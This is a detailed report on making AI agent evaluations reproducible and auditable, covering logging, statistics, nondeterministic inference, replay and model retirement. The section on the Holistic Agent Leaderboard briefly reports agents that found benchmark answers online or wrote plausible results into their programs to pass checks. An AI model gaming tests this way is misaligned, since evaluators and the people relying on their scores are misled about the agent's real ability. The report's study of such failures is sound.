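The most careful measurements of computing resources are in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. When the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work at a computer's command line, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

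The cause was how the system enforced memory limits. Each task runs in an isolated environment with a guaranteed amount of memory and a hard limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the amount the benchmark recommends, so a momentary spike in memory use ended the run. The leaderboard's system tolerated such spikes.

Anthropic then ran the same tasks with the same model and harness under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, and the success rate rose by 6 points from the first to the last. Between strict enforcement and three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in success rate was within the noise, since most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points, because agents could now solve tasks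 that they couldn't solve before, for example by installing large software packages.

So a memory limit partly determines what the test measures. One task requires fitting a statistical model, and some models begin by installing a full set of data-science tools, which under a tight limit exhausts the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, five times as much memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that evaluators record both the guaranteed amount and the hard limit, and treat leaderboard gaps below 3 points with scepticism until the set-ups are documented and matched. (It tested this rigorously only on its own models.)

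Anthropic names time limits as another influence on results but didn't measure their effect. Token limits can also distort results without anyone noticing. Epoch AI found that some providers cut answers off below their advertised limit, and others set limits too low for the test. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, but several providers allow fewer.

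### Attempts and graders

If an agent may try each task several times, the rule for combining attempts can matter more than anything else in the protocol. Suppose it has a 70% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Evaluators call the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds pass@*k*, and the chance that all of them succeed pass^*k*. For five attempts,

pass@5 = 1 − 0.3<sup>5</sup> = 99.8%, and pass^5 = 0.7<sup>5</sup> = 16.8%.

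The first number is relevant when someone can easily pick out the good attempt, as with a program that either passes its checks or doesn't. The second is relevant to an insurer, which gets only one attempt per customer.

Scores from single runs are also noisy. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. The score for one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

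Graders can have bugs too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a scoring bug that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one test, and an overly strict marking rule that led to a 17% underestimate for Opus 4.5 on another. Both graders could be fixed, but only someone who knew which version of the grader had produced an old score could tell whether to correct it.

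When a test has no simple answer key, evaluators often use a second language model as the judge. The judge needs its own configuration record, which should include the marking scheme. If the judge runs under an alias, its provider can point the alias to a different version, which can change the scores even if the tested model stays the same. The International Network recommends comparing a sample of the judge's decisions with human ones and keeping the judge's logs with those of the tested model.

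### What a complete log holds

Inspect is an open-source framework for running evaluations, published by the UK AI Security Institute. An Inspect log covers one run of a test. The general part identifies the task, dataset, model and settings and gives the overall scores. The log also has a record for each item, with the input, the expected answer, the messages and tool calls, the output and the score. The general part is enough to report the 94% figure, but an auditor needs the item records to find out which 36 claims the agent and the adjusters disagreed about and who was right.

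Kirgis and colleagues divide the contents of an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs come from the benchmark, the harness and sometimes the model's provider, so it can take some work to reconstruct exactly what the agent read. The execution is the agent's trace. The outputs include the final answer, what the grader received, the rubric it applied and its decision. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) adds the settings a reader needs to interpret a log, such as the token limit and the maximum number of steps, because without them a reader could mistake an agent that ran out of steps for one that gave up.

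The log should also include the final state of the environment. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, in which an agent may write that it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the database contains a booking. In the claims test, the grader should look for a proposal in the adjuster's queue.

Each log also needs a label stating the purpose of the run. Evaluators make many small runs to find bugs before the final one. Without labels, an outsider can't tell whether the published score came from the planned final run or from the highest-scoring of twelve runs.

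### What the traces revealed on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) shows how much information a score can leave out. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025) built it by running nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service, with several harnesses. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, and spreading them over hundreds of virtual machines cut the time from weeks to hours. The team recorded every model call, 2.5 billion tokens in all, and shared the logs. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that the data had grown to 29,923 runs of 54 models by October 2026.

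Some of the findings needed only scores and costs. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy. On a web-browsing test, one combination of model and harness cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two points.

Kapoor and colleagues examined 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks using Docent, a tool in which language models search transcripts for behaviour that the researcher describes. In eight cases on one test of web research, agents had found the official answers online. On two scientific tests, some agents had written plausible results directly into their programs to get past the checks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so faulty test environments accounted for some of the apparent inability.

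Failures that scored the same also differed greatly in how much harm they would do. An agent that declines to answer gets zero, and so does one that leaks a customer's credit card number. In the flight-booking tasks, the researchers found agents paying with the wrong card. They also found that a harness supplied with the airline customer-service test included test items among its examples, so they had to discard runs they had already paid for.

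Kirgis and colleagues later examined the same airline test with 13 models and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. Some had an answer key that contradicted the airline's policy, some gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and others had faults in the database or the grading. Removing those tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. But the search began with tasks that nearly every model failed, so it was better suited to finding errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them.

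On the sound tasks where the simulated customer presses for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and break policy. A company choosing an agent to handle claims would want to know about this difference, which the pass^5 score doesn't show.

Language models are now marking the transcripts of other language models, which is an obvious worry. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and they recommend checking the results against human labels. That seems right, but it matters which transcripts are checked. For HAL, the team examined a sample of the transcripts that Docent had flagged, which shows how often the flags were wrong but not how many shortcuts Docent missed.

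### Is 150 out of 200 better than 140?

Suppose a model passes 140 of 200 tasks and a new release passes 150. The scores are 70% and 75%. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of the work that the evaluator cares about, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

This gives standard errors of 3.2 points for the old release and 3.1 for the new one. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.24² + 3.06²) = 4.5 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the interval for the 5-point improvement runs from −3.7 to +13.7. On this calculation, the new release could be worse than the old one.

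But the results aren't independent, because both releases attempted the same tasks. Tasks that both passed or both failed tell us nothing about which is better. The evidence is in the tasks where they differ. Let *b* be the number that only the new release passed and *c* the number that only the old one passed. The standard error of the difference is then

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

The totals of 140 and 150 require *b* − *c* = 10, but they are compatible with very different values of *b* and *c*.

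| | Few tasks changed | Many tasks changed |
|---|---|---|
| Both passed | 138 | 110 |
| Only the new release passed (*b*) | 12 | 40 |
| Only the old release passed (*c*) | 2 | 30 |
| Neither passed | 48 | 20 |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.8 points | 4.2 points |
| 95% interval for the improvement | +1.4 to +8.6 | −3.2 to +13.2 |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven if the releases were equally good | 1.3% | 28% |

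There is good evidence of an improvement if few task results changed, but hardly any if many did. In the second case, the company would also have to worry about 30 tasks that used to work and now fail. Someone who has only the two totals can't tell these cases apart, which is the main statistical reason to keep results for every task.

If each task is run only once, some of the changes will be due to luck, and repeated runs help to separate these from real changes. NIST has tried more elaborate statistical models on results from 22 language models and found that these methods often measure the uncertainty more precisely. The simple formula is useful enough for the insurer. An agreement rate of 94% on 600 claims has a 95% interval of about 92% to 96%, provided those claims resemble later ones.

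Now suppose the log reveals that the old release had 30 minutes per task and the new one 60.

| | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Old release | 140 passed | Not run |
| New release | Not run | 150 passed |

The statistics still show that the second set-up did better than the first, at least if few tasks changed, but they can't show why. The old release might also have passed 150 tasks with an hour for each, in which case the improvement came from the longer time limit and not from the upgrade the company paid for. Testing on more tasks would narrow the interval but wouldn't show whether the new release or the longer time limit made the difference.

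The logs can help a little. If the new release finished all 12 of its extra tasks within 30 minutes, it probably didn't need the longer limit, unless the harness tells the agent how much time it has and the agent plans accordingly. If it took 50 minutes on most of them, the longer limit is the most likely explanation. To settle the question, someone has to run either the new release with the 30-minute limit or the old release with the longer one, which is possible only while the old release is still available.

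### Reporting schemes

Several groups have written lists of what an evaluator should report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives 28 criteria for how the reports that developers publish with new models should describe tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The criteria include the exact model version, the number of items, the grading method, the number of runs and a comparison with human experts. Outside reviewers can use the list to grade a report.

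Reed and colleagues did this for three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but none met any of the other seven. No report gave an example question or full details of how the testers had tried to get the model's best performance. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so the average report was presumably worse.

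Every Eval Ever, by Batzner and colleagues, is a common file format and public database for evaluation results from any source. It has separate fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the model, the generation settings and the meaning of each metric, with an optional file for results on individual items. Converters translate logs from Inspect and other frameworks into the format. By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Few fields are compulsory, because a strict format would have excluded most existing results. As a result, the service or platform that ran the model is missing or unknown in 98% of entries, and only 23% of entries, averaged over the 31 source formats, give a temperature.

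The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the format, also runs a site that shows how completely each result is documented. The coalition encourages developers to disclose settings such as the reasoning budget, output length, test software version, context handling and number of attempts.

In 2025, Florian Bordes and colleagues proposed Eval Factsheets, a structured way to document an evaluation. Batzner and colleagues describe it as one of several proposals that leave out the low-level settings of a run.

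NIST's draft AI 800-2 is mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems, according to the agency's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices, which include documenting the protocol's settings, considering whether to report results for each item, and limiting claims to what the test supports. The draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, but Princeton's researchers want NIST to make it a precondition for judging an agent's safety.

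| Scheme | Main users | What it calls for | Main gap for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Developers writing model reports, and their reviewers | Version, grading, uncertainty, human comparison, interpretation | Chemical and biological tests only; no requirement to keep logs |
| Every Eval Ever | Researchers, leaderboards, benchmark makers | A few compulsory fields and many optional ones | A valid record can lack the settings |
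| Eval Factsheets | People documenting an evaluation | A structured description of the evaluation | Low-level settings of the run |
| NIST AI 800-2, January 2026 draft | Technical staff who run tests | Documented settings, item results, qualified claims | Voluntary; transcripts only an emerging practice |

The NIST draft fits the insurer's case most closely, and Every Eval Ever would provide a ready-made file format. STREAM was written for a different danger, but its question about what result would rule out a capability is a good one for any company to answer before testing. The insurer's record includes an agreement rate of 94% but not the rate that would have stopped the release.

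### What can stay private

Evaluators have good reasons not to publish everything. Once test questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and agents with internet access can look up the answers. Transcripts from a biological weapons test could help someone build such a weapon. A company's prompts and tools may be trade secrets, and the insurer's test set consists of real customers' claims.

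An evaluator can still publish much of the record without revealing any questions, including the protocol, the number of excluded items and the rule for failed runs. It can also give each item a code and publish the codes of the items each release passed, which is enough for the paired calculation above.

Kirgis and colleagues propose removing identifying details from transcripts and giving independent evaluators restricted access to them. For hazardous material, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer leave it out of the public report, give it to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, likewise combines thorough documentation with selective sharing. Publishing one sample question, redacted if necessary, also helps readers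 see what an evaluation tests. The report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons, and Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

Restricted access answers most of the objections, but fewer people then read the transcripts. After Kirgis and colleagues finished their work on the airline test, they discovered that another team had already found many of the same errors. The two teams could check each other's work because the tasks were public. With a private test, one auditor may be the only outsider who ever reads the transcripts, and she still needs a way to confirm that they come from the run that produced the published score.

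## Can a recorded run be repeated?

One way to check a record is to run the agent again and see whether the same thing happens. Repeating a run can mean four different things, which are useful for different audit questions.

| Aim | Audit question | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Identical output | Did this model, given this input, really write this text? | The same weights, settings, seed, serving software and chips, in a deterministic mode |
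| Same result on replay | Given what the tools returned that day, does the agent decide the same way again? | The configuration record and every tool result |
| Same distribution of results | Does the agent usually decide this way, or was it bad luck? | The configuration record and many runs |
| Fresh grading of the old trace | Was the recorded run acceptable by a better or stricter measure? | A complete trace, but no model |

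The auditor in the claims case mostly wants to know whether the agent is likely to make the same mistake with other customers. Reproducing one rejection word for word wouldn't tell her that, though it would help if she suspected that somebody had edited the saved answer.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same text

Repeating a request at temperature zero often gives different text because of rounding, even though the serving software always takes the most probable token.

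Computers keep only a limited number of digits. Suppose one keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right,

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000,

because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first,

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run models. The sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 is about 1.0078 or exactly 1, depending on the order in which they are added. With 32-bit numbers, both orders gave the same result.

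A model computes a huge number of such sums for every token, and the order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. Servers process several customers' requests together as a batch. If the batch is large, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can compute a whole sum for one request. If it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. The calculations for the insurer's request can therefore be rounded differently on a busy Monday morning than at midnight, and the insurer cannot know which other requests were in the batch.

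Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions partly to the timing of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He, rejects this explanation for language models. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits each time, but the result for one row changes when that row is part of a larger batch. This makes repeatable output more achievable, because software can fix the order of a sum more easily than it can control which processor finishes first.

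Rounding differences are tiny and usually have no visible effect, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead, and every later token depended on a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are true.

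Small differences between runs have more chance to grow when a model reasons at length. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model with 7 billion weights on a set of maths problems under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The outputs diverged on over 90% of the problems in BF16 and on 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. On a harder set of only 30 problems, the standard deviation of BF16 accuracy across the 12 set-ups was about 9 percentage points. Full 32-bit arithmetic roughly doubled memory use and running time.

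An agent has even more chances to diverge, because a different word in a search can bring back a different document. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. If every step of an agent run had an independent 2.5% chance of diverging, a 40-step run would repeat in full with probability 0.975<sup>40</sup>, or about 36%. For a 200-step run, the probability would be less than 1%. The chance of diverging varies a great deal between real steps, and a claims agent that has just opened a file may have only one sensible thing to do next, but a long run is still unlikely to repeat exactly on ordinary servers.

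### Serving software that gives repeatable text

Batch-invariant kernels fix this. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, and a batch-invariant one adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 of the Feynman answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual kernels, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

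Two widely used open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now have a deterministic mode. *Batch Invariance* still labels vLLM's mode as beta and lists the models on which the developers have validated it, including several from DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI's open gpt-oss family. The mode supports recent Nvidia GPUs and some AMD and Intel chips. SGLang's mode also works above temperature zero. If each request has a recorded seed, the random draws repeat too, so a company could use this mode at the insurer's temperature of 0.2.

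An auditor should still ask for a test on the exact model and set-up. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls a system deterministic if, with the model and deployment fixed, the same prompt and random seed always give bitwise-identical scores for every candidate token. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, both programs failed in every category of test. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of validated models, so vLLM's failure is a limit of the mode more than a broken promise. Different scores also don't always lead to different words.

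The quickest way to check a saved answer is to feed the whole text back to the model and recompute the scores in one pass, instead of generating the answer again token by token. When Qin and colleagues did this with Llama in one SGLang configuration, only 3 of 384 scores matched. An auditor using that configuration could have wrongly concluded that an accurate record was false.

Deterministic serving is uncommon because it slows servers down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35%. *CoRun* (2026) found that a server could produce up to 74% less text. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single deterministic request could slow down every other request in the same batch, and companies largely limited deterministic inference to debugging and verification. In the newest results, Xin and colleagues greatly reduced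 the slowdown by keeping most of the fast kernels and fixing only the choices that depended on the batch. Their method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes.

None of this helps customers of a closed model unless the provider adopts it. Some customers can no longer request temperature zero. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature, and earlier versions reject non-default temperatures for Claude 4.7 and later models.

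### Replay with recorded tool results

A replay doesn't need identical text. The harness runs the agent again, but software that looks up results in the old trace takes the place of the tools. For the rejected claim, a replay that stays on course goes like this:

1. The harness loads the recorded configuration, including prompt version 41 and the two memory notes, and gives the model the customer's claim.
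2. The model calls for the policy. The replay software finds the same call in the trace and returns the result from March, although the live database has changed since.
3. The model searches the 2025 terms for "burst pipe exclusion". The software returns the recorded timeout, because the error is part of what the model had to work with.
4. The model repeats the search without the year and receives clause 7.3 of the 2024 terms.
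5. The model proposes a rejection. The software saves the proposal, but doesn't put it in an adjuster's queue or send a letter.

Suppose that at step 4 the model repeats the 2025 search, which would have been the better choice. The trace contains only one result for that search, the timeout at 10:14:07. A second attempt might have returned the right clause or timed out again, but none was made on 9 March, so the software has no real result to return.

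The replay software can stop and report the step at which the replay diverged from the recorded run. It can also query a saved copy of the document index, which gives a reasonable idea of what a working search would have found. Calling the live tool would bring documents from November into a run from March. A language model could generate a plausible result, but the auditor would then be studying something invented. If the replay continues past this point, the software should label everything after it as hypothetical.

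The replay software needs a careful rule for deciding whether a call matches a recorded one. If the recorded search was "burst pipe exclusion" and the model now searches for "burst pipes exclusion", a strict comparison ends the replay because of a trivial difference. A looser rule avoids this but may return the recorded result of a query with a different meaning. The software should also track the order of calls, because an identical request can fail at one moment and succeed at the next.

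Replay is most reliable for testing the harness. If the software supplies the recorded model outputs as well as the tool results, no randomness remains. Even if the model no longer exists, an auditor can then check whether version 3.8 of the harness assembled the contexts in the trace or dropped part of the claim file.

An auditor can also change one thing, for instance by restoring prompt version 40, and replay the rest. Hagar's memory experiment likewise kept the search results fixed. But the more a new prompt changes the agent's behavior, the sooner the agent tends to make a tool call that has no recorded result.

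### One decision, many times

The auditor can study a single decision without needing the missing results. The trace contains the exact context the model had after the timeout, so she can send that context to the same snapshot 200 times and look only at the next tool call. She doesn't have to run any of those calls, so it doesn't matter that most of them have no recorded result.

Suppose the model drops the year in 60 of the 200 trials. The rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 36%, and the insurer has a fault that will affect other customers when searches time out. If the model never drops the year in 200 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, so she couldn't rule out that the error in the March run was bad luck. At an insurer with 100,000 claims a year, an error in even 1.5% of timeouts could affect many letters.

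Repeating the whole run provides more information but requires a working copy of the environment. Menzo and colleagues recommend fixing the number of trials and the sampling rule for each set-up and reporting both. The average then measures typical performance, while the spread and the worst results show how reliable the agent is.

Averages are also much less sensitive to rounding than individual texts. Yuan and colleagues found that average scores varied with batch size and GPU count, with a standard deviation of up to 1.7 points in BF16 on the 30-problem test with 16 runs per problem. They attribute most of this to limited precision, but with so few problems and runs, ordinary sampling alone could produce a spread of one or two points. For the model with the largest spread, the standard deviation fell to under 0.4 with 64 runs. Someone who wants to know how an agent usually behaves doesn't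 normally need deterministic kernels if she can run it enough times.

### Copies of files, databases and web pages

To repeat whole runs, the insurer must recreate the agent's surroundings as they were. Files are the easiest part. Engineers can save the agent's working folder together with a container image, which packages a program with the software it depends on. Menzo and colleagues distinguish between the requested configuration and the resolved one. The requested configuration might be "version 2 or later" of a library, while the resolved configuration gives the version that the computer installed. The record needs both to show what the engineers intended and what ran.

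A database copy from the night before may be too old if staff changed the customer's policy at nine in the morning. Some databases keep the history of every row and can answer a query as of 10:14 on 9 March. Otherwise the insurer can combine the nightly copy with a log of later changes. The agent's own writes should go to a temporary copy, so that the 200th trial starts from the same data as the first.

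Web pages are the hardest part of a run to repeat. An address can lead to different text a month later, or to nothing, and the same page may look different to visitors from different countries. The harness should therefore save the content it received and the time, not just the address. These copies cover only the pages the agent opened. If the agent follows a different link in a rerun, the auditor has no saved page to supply, as with an unrecorded search. For a planned test, evaluators can save a collection of pages beforehand and block the live internet, but a company can't do this for everything a working agent might look up.

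The record should also include the date and time of the run. If a claims agent checks in March whether a customer reported damage within 30 days, a replay in November will get a different answer unless it also sets the date back to March.

### Grading an old run again

An auditor may be able to learn what she needs without repeating anything. For agents in high-energy physics, Menzo and colleagues propose a trial record that is complete enough for someone to grade a run again later without using the model. It contains:

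- the requested and resolved configuration, with software versions
- the prompts and the descriptions of the tools
- the full trace, including anything the researchers did during the run
- the files, plots and fitted results that the agent produced
- the evidence behind the grade, and the version of the marking scheme
- how the run ended, and what resources it used

The last item helps to separate a failure in the physics from a crash. The saved products are needed because a physics result may be a formula, a number with a tolerance or a whole distribution, and each has to be compared differently. If reviewers later decide that a tolerance was too strict, they can mark the saved number again. Intermediate calculations also have to be recorded if the marking scheme is to give credit for them.

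Menzo and colleagues define reproducibility as "preserving the declared condition, realized environment, and evidence behind the score". This modest definition doesn't guarantee that a second run would turn out the same way, but a record can satisfy it. Their record is still a proposal. In September 2026, the accompanying benchmarking software was in preparation, and physicists had not agreed on a common standard.

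The insurer could use the same approach on its test of 2 February. The original grader only checked whether the agent agreed with the adjusters. A new grader could check the saved traces to see whether each cited clause came from the right year's terms. This might show that the agent reached some of the matching decisions for the wrong reason. The regrading would cost almost nothing, but it would apply only to prompt version 40, because the only existing runs used that version.

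### When the model is gone

An auditor can run the model again only while its snapshot is available, and providers retire snapshots after a year or two. After that, the auditor can still grade old traces if somebody has kept them.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model return an error. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a snapshot dated 29 September 2025, was retired on 30 November 2026. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and image models, and sometimes only about two weeks for previews. It may give less if safety or compliance requires it. In practice, it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which shut down on 14 January 2027. Microsoft sets the retirement date for models on its Azure cloud 18 months after launch, but reserves the right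 to retire a model at shorter notice in an emergency.

These notice periods are meant to give engineers time to move to a new model, and they are short compared with how long a dispute can last. If the insurer's provider had announced in June that the January snapshot would close in August, nobody would have known that an auditor would want it in November. A company that receives such a notice should rerun each case still in dispute many times on the old model before it closes.

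An auditor who gets an error message at least knows that the model has gone. Databricks, a data platform that resells access to models, has instead automatically redirected calls for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 19 November 2026. Rerunning a Gemini 3.6 Flash call there would appear to work but would test the wrong model. Resale platforms set their own retirement dates, but some keep a model for longer than its developer does. Databricks offered Claude Sonnet 4 until 9 October 2026, almost four months after Anthropic retired it from its own API.

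Fine-tuned models, which a customer has trained further on its own data, are easier to lose. OpenAI shuts them down together with the model they are based on. From 6 January 2027, existing customers also cannot start new self-serve training jobs, so they cannot simply train a replacement from the same data. OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to keep a model available after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity with the sales team.

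Other parts of the configuration can disappear too. OpenAI scheduled its stored, reusable prompts and its evaluation dashboard to shut down on 30 November 2026. A company that kept its prompt history only there needed to export it before then. Google shut down a preview of its Antigravity agent on 5 October 2026, and the replacement has different tools. For example, "list_files" became "list_dir", so replay software that matches calls by name would fail the first time the agent listed a folder.

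A developer can retire a model without deleting its weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It did not promise to let outsiders run them. Anthropic said it retires models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to the number it serves.

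Claude Opus 3 is so far the only exception. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, still offers it to paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API. Anthropic hasn't committed to doing the same for its other models, though it hopes to make past ones available again at some point. An auditor who needs Sonnet 4.5 today would have to find another platform that still offers it or persuade Anthropic to run the preserved weights. Reproducing the identical text would also require Anthropic to recreate the serving software and hardware of the time, which its commitment to keep the weights doesn't cover.

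## How can an agent that changes every week be audited?

On 2 February the insurer tested one configuration of its claims agent. On 24 February it changed the prompt, and from then on it had no test results for the agent it was using. Suppose that in a year the model changes 4 times, the system prompt 24 times, the tool definitions 50 times and the harness 100 times, always separately. Counting the configuration it started with, the insurer will have run up to

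1 + 4 + 24 + 50 + 100 = 179 configurations.

The total is lower if some changes go out together or a rollback restores an old configuration, but the pace is realistic. For example, Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 between 10 and 20 April 2026.

Each configuration lasts about two days on average and, at 100,000 claims a year, handles about 560 claims. Quarterly tests cover 4 of the 179 configurations, so only about 2,200 claims go through a tested configuration. Testing every combination in advance is impractical, because 5 models, 25 prompts, 51 sets of tool definitions and 101 harness versions can combine in 643,875 ways. The auditor has to find out which configuration handled a given claim, and then judge whether results from a tested configuration still apply to it.

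### One identifier for the whole configuration

A combined version identifier reduces the configuration record to one short code. The harness can compute it when a run starts:

1. It writes out the record in a fixed format, since the same settings in a different order would give a different hash.
2. It hashes each part separately, using the full text of the prompt and the tool definitions.
3. It hashes the list of those hashes, which gives the identifier.
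4. It stores the record once under that identifier, and adds the identifier to the log of every run.

If H is a hash function such as SHA-256, then

ID = H(H(model and settings), H(prompt), H(tools), H(index), H(harness)).

For the claims agent, the codes might look like this, shortened to four characters.

| Part | Test of 2 February | Run of 9 March |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | a41c | a41c |
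| System prompt | 77e0 | 19bd |
| Tool definitions | 03f6 | 03f6 |
| Document index | c2d8 | 6b15 |
| Harness | 90aa | 90aa |
| Combined identifier | 5e27 | e8f3 |

The combined identifiers differ, so the test results are for a different configuration from the one that rejected the claim. The separate codes show that both the prompt and the document index had changed. The auditor already knew about the prompt, but the insurer had also rebuilt the index on 1 March, which the waiver of 24 February didn't cover. If the rebuild moved the 2024 terms up the search results, it may have contributed to the mistake.

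A new identifier proves only that something changed. Correcting a typo in the prompt produces one, just as rewriting the grounds for rejection does. Two runs with the same identifier can also behave differently, because the hash leaves out several things:

- The provider can change its servers without changing the model name, as in Anthropic's three faults of 2025.
- The owner of a remote tool can rewrite its code and leave the definition alone.
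- The agent's memory differs from one customer to the next. Including it would give almost every run its own identifier, so it is better to hash the memory separately and store that code with the trace.
- Live data, such as the policy database, changes all day.

The harness should compute the identifier from what it has loaded. tianpan.co's *The Compliance Audit That Asked Which Model Produced Which Output* warns against inferring the version later from a configuration file, because the file gives the current setting instead of the one in use on the day of the decision. It recommends logging each change of model as an event, with the person responsible and the test results that supported the change.

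### Changing one component at a time

If the agent behaves differently after several changes, the identifiers can't show which change was responsible. The best way to find out is to run an experiment that varies one component and holds the rest fixed. Hagar built TRACE for this purpose, and the memory study is a good example of how to do it.

TRACE pins its harness, Pi, to version 0.85.1. The researcher writes a complete baseline configuration and a set of conditions that each override part of it. In the memory study, one condition had no memory, and each of the other nine had a short memory about the user. One of these memories was a placebo, "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk." The others stated the user's political party, occupation, favourite publisher or distrust of mainstream media.

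In the 3,000 trials, six models each answered five election questions ten times under each condition. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one that advanced a false or conspiratorial claim. TRACE shuffled the articles for each repetition but kept that order across all models and conditions, so every answer with a memory had a matching answer without one from the same model and the same ordering of articles.

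Hagar used a permutation test on these pairs to judge whether a difference was due to chance.

A stated preference for a publisher had the largest effect. When its memory stated a preference for a right-leaning publisher, GPT-6 Luna put that publisher among its first three citations in 58% of answers, up from 8%. The Claude models already cited most of the ten articles, so the preferred publisher's article mainly moved up the list. It often replaced another article in the GPT models' answers, because those models cited only about three.

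A memory that the user was a Republican moved citations to the right by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A memory that the user was a Democrat had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. The memory about a houseplant made no detectable difference on average, which is evidence that the content of the other memories mattered, not just their presence.

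The average effect of the media-distrust memory on citations of the false or conspiratorial articles hides large differences between models.

| Model | No memory | Media-distrust memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% |

Only the change for Opus 5.5 was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Some answers may have cited an article to criticise it. GPT-6 Astra never cited these articles, although the same memory moved its citations to the right more than any other model's. An auditor who had checked only GPT-6 Astra for false sources would have been badly wrong about the same agent running on Opus 5.5. A company that changes its model should therefore repeat its memory tests, even if no memory has changed.

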